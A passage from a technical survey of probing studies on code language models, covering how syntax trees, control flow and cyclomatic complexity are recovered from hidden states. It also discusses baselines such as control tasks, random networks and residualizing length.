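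Some evidence supports this. The score was nearly the same after both kinds of fine-tuning, which suggests a cause that the two fine-tuned models share, such as their pre-training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, also found UniXcoder weak at syntax before any fine-tuning. They probed each layer for 36 labels in Java that combine a token's own type with its parent's, so a parenthesis in an `if` condition gets a different label from one in a method call. UniXcoder trailed CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, particularly after layer 7. Ma and colleagues likewise suspect that the cause is its extra objectives, along with the weights it shares between encoding and decoding.

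But trailing other models after layer 7 is much less severe than falling almost to chance at layer 3. Ma and colleagues used a stronger classifier, with a hidden layer, which may account for part of the difference. Linear probes have also done well on UniXcoder, however. In INSPECT, UniXcoder came second of nine models on keyword tagging, with 73.5%. Shi and colleagues' probe still identified token types almost perfectly after UniXcoder was fine-tuned for code search. These two results show that the network as a whole retained a good deal of information about token types, but they don't rule out a drop at layer 3, because both probes could draw on layers below the third.

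The input is another possible cause. Karmakar and Robbes described node tagging as prediction from a single code token, whereas Ma and colleagues gave their models whole programs. If UniXcoder received each token alone and the probe used the summary vector at the front, then from layer 3 on that vector might contain very little information about the token. Leaving out the marker that puts UniXcoder into encoder mode could have a similar effect. In INSPECT, UniXcoder classified isolated identifiers with 75.6% accuracy, which is some evidence against this explanation, though that figure is again from its best layer.

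The input seems a more likely cause than pre-training, but confirming this would require probing the frozen UniXcoder at every layer, once with the token alone and once with the token inside its method. Accuracy should collapse at layer 3 in both cases if pre-training is the cause, but only when the token is alone if the input is the cause.

### What a larger encoder changes

CoLSBERT has about twelve times as many parameters as CodeBERT. Its clearest advantage is on code length, where it leads the other models by 11 to 21 points after fine-tuning on code search and by 14 to 24 after fine-tuning on clone detection. On node types, it is one point ahead of CodeBERT after code search and four points behind after clone detection. On complexity, it ties with UniXcoder after code search and leads by three points after clone detection. Its better complexity score, 40.5%, is below the 42.7% that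 BERT reached in 2021 with no training on code. However, CoLSBERT's score comes from the last layer of a fine-tuned model, while BERT was frozen.

The researchers attribute CoLSBERT's lead on code length to the amount of code it was trained on, and suggest that extra pre-training objectives may have hurt the other models. The second explanation fits the scores poorly, because UniXcoder has the most objectives of the three smaller models but does better on length than CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT after both kinds of fine-tuning.

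CoLSBERT differs from the other models in more than size. It trained on 304 GB of code, while the dataset behind the smaller models has less than 5 GB. Its vectors are also longer, which gives a linear probe for ten classes 19,210 parameters, compared with 7,690 on CodeBERT. The researchers had also trained encoders of four sizes on the same data, which would have allowed a fairer test, but they report no probes of those models.

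Results from other model designs are not strong evidence that size helps, either. Ma and colleagues included StarCoder, a decoder-only model with 15 billion parameters, and found that it and two other large models had no obvious advantage over the 12-layer models on syntax. Three of the CoLSBERT researchers have since moved to decoder-only models. *Towards Better Code Understanding in Decoder-Only Models with Contrastive Learning*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues, starts from the observation that such models write code well but often do less well at code search and clone detection.

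## Probes that recover the syntax tree, 2022 to 2024

Tagging every node correctly would still leave most of a syntax tree unknown. In `(x>0)&&(y>0)`, the labels would show that `x` and `y` both belong to comparisons, but not which `0` goes with which variable. Keyword tagging reveals even less about how tokens connect. In 2022, two groups published probes for these connections. One probe predicted how far apart tokens are in the tree, and the other rebuilt the whole tree with its labels.

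### Tree distance as distance between vectors

Hewitt and Manning devised the structural probe for English in 2019, and Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, adapted it to code. The probe predicts tree distance, the number of edges on the path between two tokens in the syntax tree. This is the part of the tree for `f` that covers `if(x>0)`, with every token shown:

```
if_statement
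├─ if
└─ parenthesized_expression
   ├─ (
   ├─ binary_expression
   │  ├─ x
   │  ├─ >
   │  └─ 0
   └─ )
```

The path from `x` to `0` goes up to the `binary_expression` and back down, so their distance is 2. The distance from `(` to `x` is 3, and from `if` to `x` it is 4. Tokens are always leaves, so any two are at least 2 apart.

The probe consists of a single matrix B, which turns each hidden state h into a new vector Bh. Training looks for the B that minimizes

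Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where the outer sum runs over the training functions, the inner one over all pairs of tokens in a function, and n is the function's number of tokens. The squared distance between two converted vectors should therefore equal the tree distance between the tokens.

Suppose each hidden state has four numbers, (1, 0, 0, 7) for `x` and (0, 0, 1, 3) for `0`. The difference is (1, 0, −1, 4), and the squared distance is 1 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 18. A matrix B that drops the fourth number leaves (1, 0, −1), with a squared distance of 2, which is the correct tree distance. The fourth number might encode whether a token is a name or a numeral, which is useful but doesn't affect the shape of the tree.

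The distance has to be squared because ordinary distances cannot reproduce a tree. `x`, `>` and `0` are each one edge from their parent and two edges from each other. With ordinary distances, every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the parent, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, each token can sit one unit from the parent, at right angles to the others, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2.

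Wan and colleagues trained a separate probe matrix B for each layer of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on Python, Java and PHP functions of up to 100 tokens. They scored it by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the order of the predicted distances matches that of the true ones. On Python, CodeBERT scored 0.60 at layer 0, 0.69 at layer 1 and about 0.85 at layer 5, its best layer. GraphCodeBERT also peaked at layer 5, with 0.86.

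The score of 0.60 is high for vectors that contain no context. Tokens that are close together in the text tend to be close in the tree, so a probe could get much of this score from token positions if the starting vectors include them. The rise from 0.60 to 0.85 is a better measure of what the layers contribute than 0.85 alone. GraphCodeBERT leads by only 0.01 at layer 5, and its additional training concerned data flow rather than syntax trees, yet Wan and colleagues take its lead as a sign that including syntax in training helps.

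The structural probe is still used for natural language. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits one at successive points of a large language model and rebuilds each sentence's tree as the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the least total distance. This works for dependency trees, in which every node is a word. In a syntax tree for code, the inner nodes have no tokens and therefore no vectors. A minimum spanning tree over the tokens of `if(x>0)` would link the tokens directly and omit the `if_statement` and `binary_expression` nodes.

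### Trees from attention

Wan and colleagues also looked for the tree in the models' attention weights, and there the best layers came later. They counted how often a weight above 0.3 linked two tokens with the same parent. The highest proportion was 67% in CodeBERT, for a head in layer 11, and 59% in GraphCodeBERT, for a head in layer 12. (A head is one of the 12 separate attention computations in each layer.)

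Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, showed that the measured match between attention and the syntax tree depends heavily on the attention threshold. A cutoff of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of all attention weights. The remaining weights may mostly link related tokens but miss the great majority of related pairs. With a cutoff of 0.05 and a score that also counts missing links, the attention of encoder-only models matched the tree less well in the deeper layers, the opposite of the earlier result. Across all their models, they found attention links for only 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations.

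They also object that a head can score well just by attending to the next token, which usually has a syntactic relation to the current one. This objection may not apply to the 67% figure, because Wan and colleagues state in a footnote that they excluded adjacent tokens.

In a third experiment, Wan and colleagues built trees without training a probe. They measured how much each token differed from the next, in either its hidden state or its attention weights, split the code at the largest difference, and repeated this within each part. Attention gave better trees than hidden states, and the best F1 scores, 45.4 for CodeBERT and 51.3 for GraphCodeBERT, came from layer 8. A rule that always splits off the first token scores 26.4, because syntax trees for code lean to the right. Adding a mild preference for such trees raised the two models' scores to 50.2 and 54.8, both at layer 9.

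The layer 8 and layer 5 results may be compatible. A layer computes its attention weights from the previous layer's hidden states, so attention can follow the tree only if those hidden states already contain some information about it. The difference may also come from the method, since this experiment compared raw hidden states without using a matrix B to remove information irrelevant to the tree.

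### How AST-Probe turns a tree into lists

In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the whole tree, including the labels of the inner nodes. A probe outputs numbers and classes, so they needed a way to write a tree as lists that can be turned back into the same tree. They adapted one from Shen and colleagues' work on English.

The first step makes the tree binary, so that every inner node has exactly two children. In `(x>0)`, the `binary_expression` has three children, so the method joins the last two, `>` and `0`, under a filler node, ∅. It also joins the comparison and the closing parenthesis under a filler node. If an inner node has only one child and that child is also an inner node, the method merges the two nodes.

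The second step goes through the gaps between neighboring tokens. For each gap, it finds the lowest node that covers both neighbors, then records that node's height above the leaves and its label:

| Gap | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| between `(` and `x` | 4 | parenthesized_expression |
| between `x` and `>` | 2 | binary_expression |
| between `>` and `0` | 1 | ∅ |
| between `0` and `)` | 3 | ∅ |

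The list d holds the heights, and the list c holds the labels. For each token, a third list, u, holds the labels of any inner nodes that cover only that token. For instance, `break` in a Python program gets the label `break_statement`. In `(x>0)`, all five entries of u are empty.

To rebuild the tree, one splits the code at the greatest height, then does the same within each part. The 4 separates `(` from the rest, the 3 separates `)` from `x>0`, the 2 separates `x` from `>0`, and the 1 separates the last two tokens. Each split becomes a node with the label from c. Removing the filler nodes and attaching their children to the node above restores the original tree. Only the ranking of the heights matters, so 40, 20, 10 and 30 would produce the same tree.

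*CoHalLo* (2025) later used this representation in a method for locating hallucinated code, in which a probe predicts such lists from a model's hidden states.

### The syntactic subspace

AST-Probe predicts all three lists from a small part of each hidden state. The rows of its matrix B have length 1, are perpendicular to each other, and span what Hernández López and colleagues call the syntactic subspace. Multiplying a hidden state by B projects it onto that subspace and discards the rest. Unlike the structural probe's B, this matrix cannot stretch some directions and shrink others.

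The probe then uses simple geometry within the subspace:

- The squared distance between the projections of two neighboring tokens predicts the height of the gap.
- The difference between the two projections predicts the gap's label. The probe learns one vector per label and picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference.
- A token's own projection predicts its entry in u in the same way.

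Training minimizes

L = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

The last term keeps the rows of B perpendicular and of length 1. L_c and L_u are standard classification losses. L_d penalizes a pair of gaps unless the predicted value for the gap with the higher true value is at least 1 above the prediction for the other. If the probe predicts 5.0 for the gap after `(` and 3.5 for the gap after `x`, there is no penalty. If it predicts 3.8 and 3.5, the order is right but the margin is only 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7.

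With 128 rows, B has 98,304 parameters, about thirteen times as many as the linear probe for ten classes of complexity. A probe that large could conceivably learn common code patterns by itself, so Hernández López and colleagues checked this with two baselines, CodeBERT's layer 0 and a CodeBERT with trained token embeddings but random weights in all 12 layers.

To estimate the size of the subspace, they varied the number of rows in B from 8 to 512. Scores peaked between 64 and 128 rows for every model and language, which is 8 to 17% of the 768 dimensions. With fewer rows, the subspace is too small to hold all the syntactic information. As the number of rows grows well beyond that range, B approaches a rotation of the full vector, and the distances also reflect everything else the model stores about a token.

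That second effect depends on the probe's design. A matrix that could shrink directions would lose little from extra rows, because it could reduce the unhelpful directions to almost nothing. Syntax therefore outweighs other information in 64 to 128 directions. Directions outside the subspace may still contain some syntax mixed with much else.

The subspace could also explain why the trees that Wan and colleagues built from hidden states were poor. They compared all 768 dimensions, and if Hernández López and colleagues are right, most of those have little to do with syntax. The AST-Probe paper also points out that the scoring compared unlabeled binary trees with real syntax trees, which differ in kind, and involved a random choice of tokens. These problems make the F1 scores of 45 to 55 hard to interpret.

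### Scores and best layers

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code snippets per language and tested it on 4,000. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label and its first and last tokens all match the true tree. These are the F1 scores in percent, with each model's best layer in parentheses:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, layer 0 only | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
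| CodeBERT, random layers | 37.1 (10) | 36.4 (11) | 46.9 (11) |
| RoBERTa | 68.4 (5) | 65.8 (8) | 76.5 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 (4) | 64.6 (5) | 78.5 (4) |
| CodeT5, encoder | 70.2 (7) | 67.1 (6) | 77.9 (8) |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 (5) | 71.9 (5) | 81.3 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 (4) | 72.0 (4) | 82.2 (5) |

The baselines measure how much a probe can predict from each token's starting vector alone, which the 2021 study of node tagging did not report. On Python, a probe on that vector reaches a little under half of CodeBERT's best score. Adding layers with random weights barely raises this, so the rest of the score comes from what the layers learned in training.

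The models did not need training on code to encode the syntax tree. RoBERTa, trained on English, beats the random network by 31 points on Python, compared with 38 for CodeBERT. Matching brackets and grouping neighboring words into phrases are also useful in English, and these abilities may carry over to code. BERT's strong results in 2021 had already raised the question of whether training on code was necessary, but AST-Probe is a harder test than node tagging, and a token's spelling cannot explain RoBERTa's score.

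GraphCodeBERT scored lowest on node types in 2021 but scores highest here, leading CodeBERT by less than one point in each language. Karmakar and Robbes had suspected that it did poorly because the task gave the probe only one token. The new result fits that explanation, since AST-Probe uses the vectors of a whole snippet.

In CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the best layer is 4 or 5, almost exactly where Wan and colleagues found the peak for tree distance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from fully independent studies, because both groups took their code from CodeSearchNet and both probes measure distances between projected vectors. CodeT5 peaks later, at layers 6 to 8. CodeBERTa's best layers, 4 and 5, are in the second half of its six layers. Hernández López and colleagues describe all of these as middle layers.

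### Routes from the root

Troshin and Chirkova's probes, also from 2022, locate each token by its route from the root instead of its distance from other tokens. Within `(x>0)`, the route to `x` is [2,1], the route to `0` is [2,3] and the route to `(` is [1]. Routes contain the same information about shape as distances do. The routes to `x` and `0` share their first step and then have one step each, so the tokens are 2 apart. The routes to `(` and `x` share no steps, so those tokens are 1 + 2 = 3 apart. The routes to all the tokens are enough to draw the whole unlabeled tree.

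The task was more limited than that, because the probe chose among only the 15 most common routes. These are probably short or belong to parts that nearly every method has, such as the return type and the opening brace. This may be why the best models had an error rate of only about 1%, while AST-Probe's best F1 score was far from perfect. The low error shows that the hidden states represent common positions very well, but not how well they represent the deeply nested code where trees differ most.

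In a second task, the probe predicted the depth of the whole method's syntax tree from the average of all hidden states. The baseline was a regression on the number of tokens, since longer methods tend to have deeper trees. The probe predicted depth more accurately than this baseline, with an average error of 0.82 to 0.87 levels for PLBART and CodeT5.

Troshin and Chirkova also tested whether the hidden states reflect scope, which depends on how blocks are nested. They inserted a statement that prints a variable, either inside the block that declares it or after that block ends, where the variable no longer exists. The probe classified each use as valid or invalid from the variable's hidden state alone. It was wrong in 1.4% of cases for CodeT5 and 4.2% for PLBART. The variable's name doesn't indicate whether the use is valid, so the hidden state must contain information about which block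 the variable is in.

As with routes, the middle layers usually did best on depth and scope, though the researchers published the layer-by-layer results only as curves. The clearest exception among their tasks was guessing a variable's name from its use, where the last layers did best. That task closely resembles restoring hidden tokens, which models do at the end of the network.

Fine-tuning weakened some of this information. When Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART on five tasks, it lost the most after training for clone detection and defect detection, and almost nothing after training to translate Python into Java. Translation requires the model to reproduce a program's structure, while the detection tasks need only one answer per program, which they suspect the model can find from superficial clues.

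### Objections to tree distance

Ma and colleagues consider tree distance a poor measure of syntactic closeness. One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
if (a > b): return a
else:       return b
```

In the syntax tree, the `a` in the condition is closer to `b` (2 edges) than to the `a` after `return` (4 edges). In CodeBERT's vectors, it is farther from `b` (a distance of 85.45) than from the other `a` (65.78).

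This example uses raw hidden states, in which the two occurrences of `a` are close because they are the same variable. The structural probe and AST-Probe use the matrix B to remove such similarities before measuring distance, so the example does not count against them. The objection does apply to the trees that Wan and colleagues built without a probe.

Their other example is a function `f(int b, int c)` in which the parameter `b` is 4 edges from `c` and also 4 edges from a `return` statement at the end of the body. A programmer would say that `b` has much more in common with `c`. Equal distances can therefore hide very different relations, and a good score on distance is weak evidence that a model distinguishes them. AST-Probe partly avoids this problem because it also predicts labels.

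Ma and colleagues replaced distances with direct questions. Their pair test asks whether two nodes belong to the same syntactic unit, such as a single assignment. In their tagging test, described in the previous section, the probe assigns each token one of 36 labels that reflect its parent in the tree. Both tests use a classifier with a hidden layer, a design taken from earlier probing work. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 100% for perfect predictions:

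MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of pairs the probe correctly accepts and correctly rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.

On the pair test, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 scored above 70% at many layers and peaked between layers 2 and 4, earlier than in any of the tests above. On the tagging test, scores rose with depth for every model except UniXcoder. CodeT5 did best around layer 10, and most models' scores dropped at the last layer.

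The early peak on pairs may have little to do with syntax. Two nodes of the same unit are usually close together in the text, so a probe can answer many questions from token positions, which are easiest to recover near the input. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that positions partly solve the task in *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?*, an earlier version of the study. They also compared CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with copies that had random weights. The score peaked at layer 2, but the advantage over the random copy grew with depth up to layer 11. A layer profile for this task will therefore look very different depending on whether it plots the score or the gain from training.

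### StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+

For the 2024 version, Ma and colleagues added three much larger models. StarCoder and CodeLlama are decoder-only models with 40 and 32 layers, and CodeT5+ is an encoder-decoder with 24 layers in each half. On the pair test, all three peaked at layers 4 and 5. These are nearly the same layer numbers as in the small models, but they are in the first sixth of a much deeper network. The scores of StarCoder and CodeLlama also rose considerably at the last layer, which Ma and colleagues do not explain.

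On the tagging test, the large models' scores improved over the first layers and then leveled off, with some ups and downs. They were far lower than the small models' scores. The study plots the results as curves, on axes that run from about 15 to 30% for the large models and from about 60 to 80% for the small ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the large models' longer vectors, with up to 6,144 numbers, contain so much other information that syntax is harder to find.

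Another possible reason is that a decoder-only model represents each token without having read what follows. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CodeT5+ scored in the same low range and its encoder reads in both directions. The gap is so large that the way the probes were trained may also be partly responsible. Training settings that suit 768-dimensional representations may work badly on representations with several thousand dimensions. Tuning a linear probe separately for each model would help rule this out.

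Anand and colleagues also conclude that larger models encode less about syntax than smaller ones. They studied models with up to 3.7 billion parameters and grouped pairs of hidden states into clusters, without training a classifier. Some of their tests concern small differences in tree distance. In a Python function header, for example, the function's name is 2 edges from `def`, an ordinary parameter is 3 and a parameter with a default value is 4. They conclude that the hidden states contain too little information to separate such cases.

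In small encoders, probes that rebuild the tree work best in the middle layers, and the best layers for AST-Probe and the structural probe are within one layer of each other. Other syntactic tasks peak elsewhere in the same models, with pairs peaking in earlier layers and tags in later ones. There is little evidence from this period for large models. Only the pair test gives a clear peak, in an early layer, and that test can be partly solved using position. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Hernández López and colleagues applied their probes to large models.

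### Edges of the control flow graph

Ma and colleagues used the same kind of pair test for relations between statements, including those that define cyclomatic complexity. For control flow, the probe had to predict whether one statement can run directly after another, which means predicting the edges of the control flow graph. For control dependence, it had to predict whether one statement decides if another runs, as `if(x>0)` does for `s+=x` in `f`.

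All the models did worst on control flow. On Java, the chart axes for the four small models run from about 35 to 45% for control flow and about 75 to 80% for control dependence. The large models followed the same order and did better in their shallow layers than in their deep ones.

Control dependence mostly follows the syntax tree, because a dependent statement usually sits inside the block of its `if` or loop. Control flow also includes jumps that the tree does not show directly, such as the return from the end of a loop body to the loop's header. A model that represented the tree well but not these jumps would produce roughly the observed scores. A probe could also estimate cyclomatic complexity fairly well from such a model, since that only requires counting decisions.

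## Whether the probes read structure, length or their own training

Longer functions tend to have more branches, so a probe for cyclomatic complexity could rely on length instead of the number of decision points. A probe can also memorize which labels go with which tokens. Either effect could produce a high score and a plausible pattern across layers even if the model doesn't represent control flow.

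### How closely complexity follows length

*Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code* (Jay, Hale and colleagues, 2009), which Karmakar and Robbes cite on this point, tested models on over 1.2 million C, C++ and Java source files and found that the number of lines predicts roughly 90% of the variance in complexity. That makes the problem look severe, but the study measured whole files, whereas the probes classify single functions.

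The link between length and complexity is weaker for single functions. In *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik (2014) found no strong linear correlation in Java methods and suggested that aggregation was the main cause of the earlier results. Suppose every method has 20 lines and is equally likely to have complexity 1 or 7. Length then can't predict a method's complexity. But a file with 10 methods has 200 lines and a total complexity of about 40, and a file with 100 methods has 2,000 lines and a total complexity of about 400, so length and complexity rise together almost perfectly across files. In an extended version of the paper, covering 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, Landman and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, because complexity varies more as functions get longer. They concluded that complexity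 is not redundant with length.

Even a moderate correlation between length and complexity can help a probe, especially with short functions. The statement `if(x>0) s+=x;` in `f` is 10 tokens long, so nine statements like it take 90 tokens. A method of 50 tokens can therefore hardly belong to INSPECT's top class, while a method of 300 tokens could belong to any of the ten. Balancing the classes probably makes length a stronger clue, because it greatly raises the share of methods with many branches, which can't be very short.

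### INSPECT's reply

Karmakar and Robbes knew of this problem and took some precautions. For operators and variables, they counted distinct ones instead of all occurrences, because totals depend more on a method's size. This doesn't work for cyclomatic complexity, which is itself a total. Their main precaution there was to have the probe predict exact classes, because a regression could score deceptively well by predicting a high value for every long method.

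Length is less useful for predicting exact classes, but it can still help. If length narrowed the answer to three neighboring classes, a probe that guessed among them would score 33%, more than six of the nine models achieved. The errors also look like those of a probe that relies on length. Such a probe would recognize class 0 fairly well, since many methods without branches are short, and would assign the rest to one low and one high class, much as the actual probes did. The regressions and classifications showed the same patterns across layers, so if length affected the layer profile, switching to classes can't have removed that effect.

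Their other argument is that PLBART came second of the nine models on length (86.7%) but last on complexity (25.1%). Across all nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.24, whereas one would expect the models to rank similarly on both tasks if the complexity probes mainly used length.

PLBART's scores also give a rough estimate of how much length alone can raise a complexity probe's accuracy. The complexity probe could use any information about length that a linear probe can find in PLBART's vectors, but it reached only 25.1%. Length alone therefore probably adds at most about 15 points above chance. CodeBERT's 39.5% and BERT's 34.6% must reflect something more. But CodeBERTa, CodeReviewer, JavaBERT and UniXcoder all scored between 28% and 29%, and length could account for nearly all of that. The estimate assumes that the methods in the two datasets cover similar lengths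 and that training found a good probe in both cases.

Karmakar and Robbes add that if length did matter more than they think, the models would be even worse at representing structure than the scores suggest. Their general conclusion that code models struggle with structure would still hold, but the layer profile could change. INSPECT's profiles for length and complexity peak in overlapping ranges of layers, so if half of a probe's information about complexity comes from length, the complexity peak may partly reflect length. Their reply shows that length can't explain the best models' scores, but not in which layers control flow is easiest to recover.

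Predicting complexity from the token count alone would be a direct test, but none of the papers that probe for complexity reports such a baseline. Shi and colleagues compare their result only with random vectors, which scored 34.8%. The closest baseline is Troshin and Chirkova's regression on token count, which predicts syntax-tree depth.

For some tasks, Troshin and Chirkova used a baseline classifier given only how often each token occurred. In two of these tasks, judging whether code is readable and telling accepted from rejected contest solutions, the pre-trained models barely beat that baseline. Token counts would be a hard baseline to beat for cyclomatic complexity, because the number of branching keywords nearly determines the label.

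### Removing length from the hidden states

Another approach is to remove length from the vectors before training the probe. Di Cicco (2026) did this for a different property, code correctness, in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. He gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight decoder-only model with 36 layers, and took the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. A linear probe then predicted whether the model's first solution would pass the tests. Prompt length also predicts success better than chance, so without this step the probe might rely on length.

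The method, called residualization, fits a straight line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the vector:

hⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ · n + rⱼ

Here hⱼ is the j-th number, n is the prompt's length in tokens, and rⱼ is what the line fails to predict. The probe receives only the remainders rⱼ. Suppose the line for one dimension is 1 + 0.1n. A prompt of 40 tokens should then have the value 5, and if the actual value is 5.6, the probe gets 0.6. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks only and repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits. These are the average scores:

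| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.881 |
| Hidden states without the linear effect of length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the linear effect of length lowered the probe's AUC by 0.039, which left it far above the AUC for length alone. Nonlinear effects of length may remain, but they could hardly explain the result, because none of the three nonlinear models Di Cicco trained on prompt length had an AUC above 0.657.

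Residualization would be harder to interpret for complexity than for correctness, because every branch in a function adds tokens, whereas a prompt's length isn't part of what makes a solution correct. If length and complexity had a correlation of 0.7 in the dataset, length would account for 0.7² = 49% of the variance in complexity. A linear probe on residualized vectors couldn't predict that part, even if the model had computed it by counting branches. A large fall in the score would therefore be ambiguous, but a small one would be good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on length.

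The comparison would also have to cover every layer to be useful for a layer profile. Di Cicco captured only layers 29 to 36, where the cross-validation scores were almost the same (0.873 to 0.878), and reported one residualized score for the whole procedure.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For a task that labels each word in a sentence, they built a second task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these random labels in training, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

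Applied to the parent nodes in `f`, a control task might look like this:

| Token | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| `x` in `for(int x : a)` | enhanced_for_statement | return_statement |
| `x` in `x>0` | binary_expression | return_statement |
| `x` in `s+=x` | assignment_expression | return_statement |
| `>` in `x>0` | binary_expression | block |

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. A probe that scored 90% on the first and 70% on the second would have a selectivity of 20 points. Hewitt and Liang measured it for parts of speech in English, with 45 labels and vectors from ELMo:

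| Vectors | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but over 20 points higher on the arbitrary one, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Limiting the rank of its weight matrix to 10 cut its accuracy on the arbitrary task to 64.0% and left its accuracy on the real task at 97.0%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers.

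Selectivity also reverses the order of the layers, since layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity, by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on layer 1 can more easily use the identity of the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. A layer profile for node types could likewise have a misleading early peak where tokens are easiest to recognize. INSPECT's keyword task avoids this with its split vocabulary.

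*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probes. Its probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on a control task, so it looked unselective although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe alone is responsible for accuracy on a control task, since the vectors may make the word itself easy to identify. This matters less when one uses the same linear probe at every layer, because differences in control accuracy then show where token identity is easiest to recover.

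### Control labels for whole functions

Control tasks can't be applied directly to complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes them simply as random labels for inputs. Random labels work for tokens because the same tokens recur in the test set. Functions rarely recur, so a probe that memorized a random label for every training function would still score only 10% on new ones, which is chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance.

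*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a related check, retraining its probes of program properties on randomly permuted labels. This can reveal a probe that fits noise but not one that relies on length, because permuting the labels breaks their link to length along with everything else.

A study of reasoning offers a better template for testing complexity probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recovering a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so the control probe can still learn how success depends on position, but nothing else. All 50 real probes in the main results outperform their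 controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

For complexity, one could shuffle the labels among functions of nearly the same length. Suppose a probe scored 39% on the real labels and 24% on the shuffled ones. Length would account for the 24%, and the other 15 points would have to come from something else. Repeating this at every layer would show how the gap between the two scores, which measures complexity beyond length, changes across the model.

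### What a network with random weights adds

A control task changes the labels the probe is trained on, while a random baseline keeps the original labels and replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. An untrained network still passes on information about tokens and their positions and mixes the vectors of different tokens. A probe's score on this network therefore measures how much it can get from the input and the architecture alone.

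This baseline can make a trained layer seem to have learned less than it did. In the table above, the probe on the untrained network scores 96.3% on parts of speech, and the probe on ELMo's second layer scores 96.6%. But the probe on the untrained network had much better access to word identity, as its control accuracy shows, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer must rely more on properties that emerged in training.

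For code, AST-Probe's random baseline gave a much clearer result, scoring about half as high as the trained CodeBERT on Python. For complexity, Shi and colleagues report only one random score for the whole network. INSPECT instead compares the code models with BERT, which measures what training on code adds to training on English. Neither comparison shows whether an untrained network would also peak in the early-middle layers.

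### Whether linear probes miss the structure

A linear probe can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a property that the model represents nonlinearly. A low score then reflects the probe's limits more than the model's. Anand and colleagues criticized earlier work on code for assuming that models encode relations linearly, and they tested the assumption on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, PLBART, several versions of CodeT5 and CodeT5+, and the decoder-only CodeGen, which has 3.7 billion parameters.

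DirectProbe groups vectors with the same label into clusters whose convex hulls, the smallest convex regions containing them, do not overlap. The encoding is linear if every label needs only one cluster, because flat boundaries can then separate the labels, and nonlinear if any label needs several. The method measures accuracy by giving each new example the label of its nearest cluster.

Each example was a pair of tokens from a Python function, and there were three tasks:

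- Tree distance: the distance between a keyword and another token in the syntax tree, from 2 to 6.
- Siblings: whether a keyword and another token have the same parent.
- Data flow: whether one variable's value comes from another, is computed from it, or neither.

For the first two, Anand and colleagues ran one version with all tokens and a harder one in which the second token had to be an identifier. The table shows the harder version, with accuracy in percent averaged over the labels:

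| Model and layer | Tree distance | Clusters for 5 distances | Siblings | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 | | 50 | 33 |
| CodeBERT, 5 | 70 | 5 | 89 | 86 |
| CodeBERT, 9 | 70 | 7 | 90 | 86 |
| CodeBERT, 12 | 62 | 7 | 83 | 83 |
| GraphCodeBERT, 5 | 67 | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, 9 | 66 | 7 | 85 | 88 |
| GraphCodeBERT, 12 | 61 | 7 | 81 | 86 |
| UniXcoder, 5 | 64 | 7 | 84 | 83 |
| UniXcoder, 9 | 56 | 7 | 80 | 81 |
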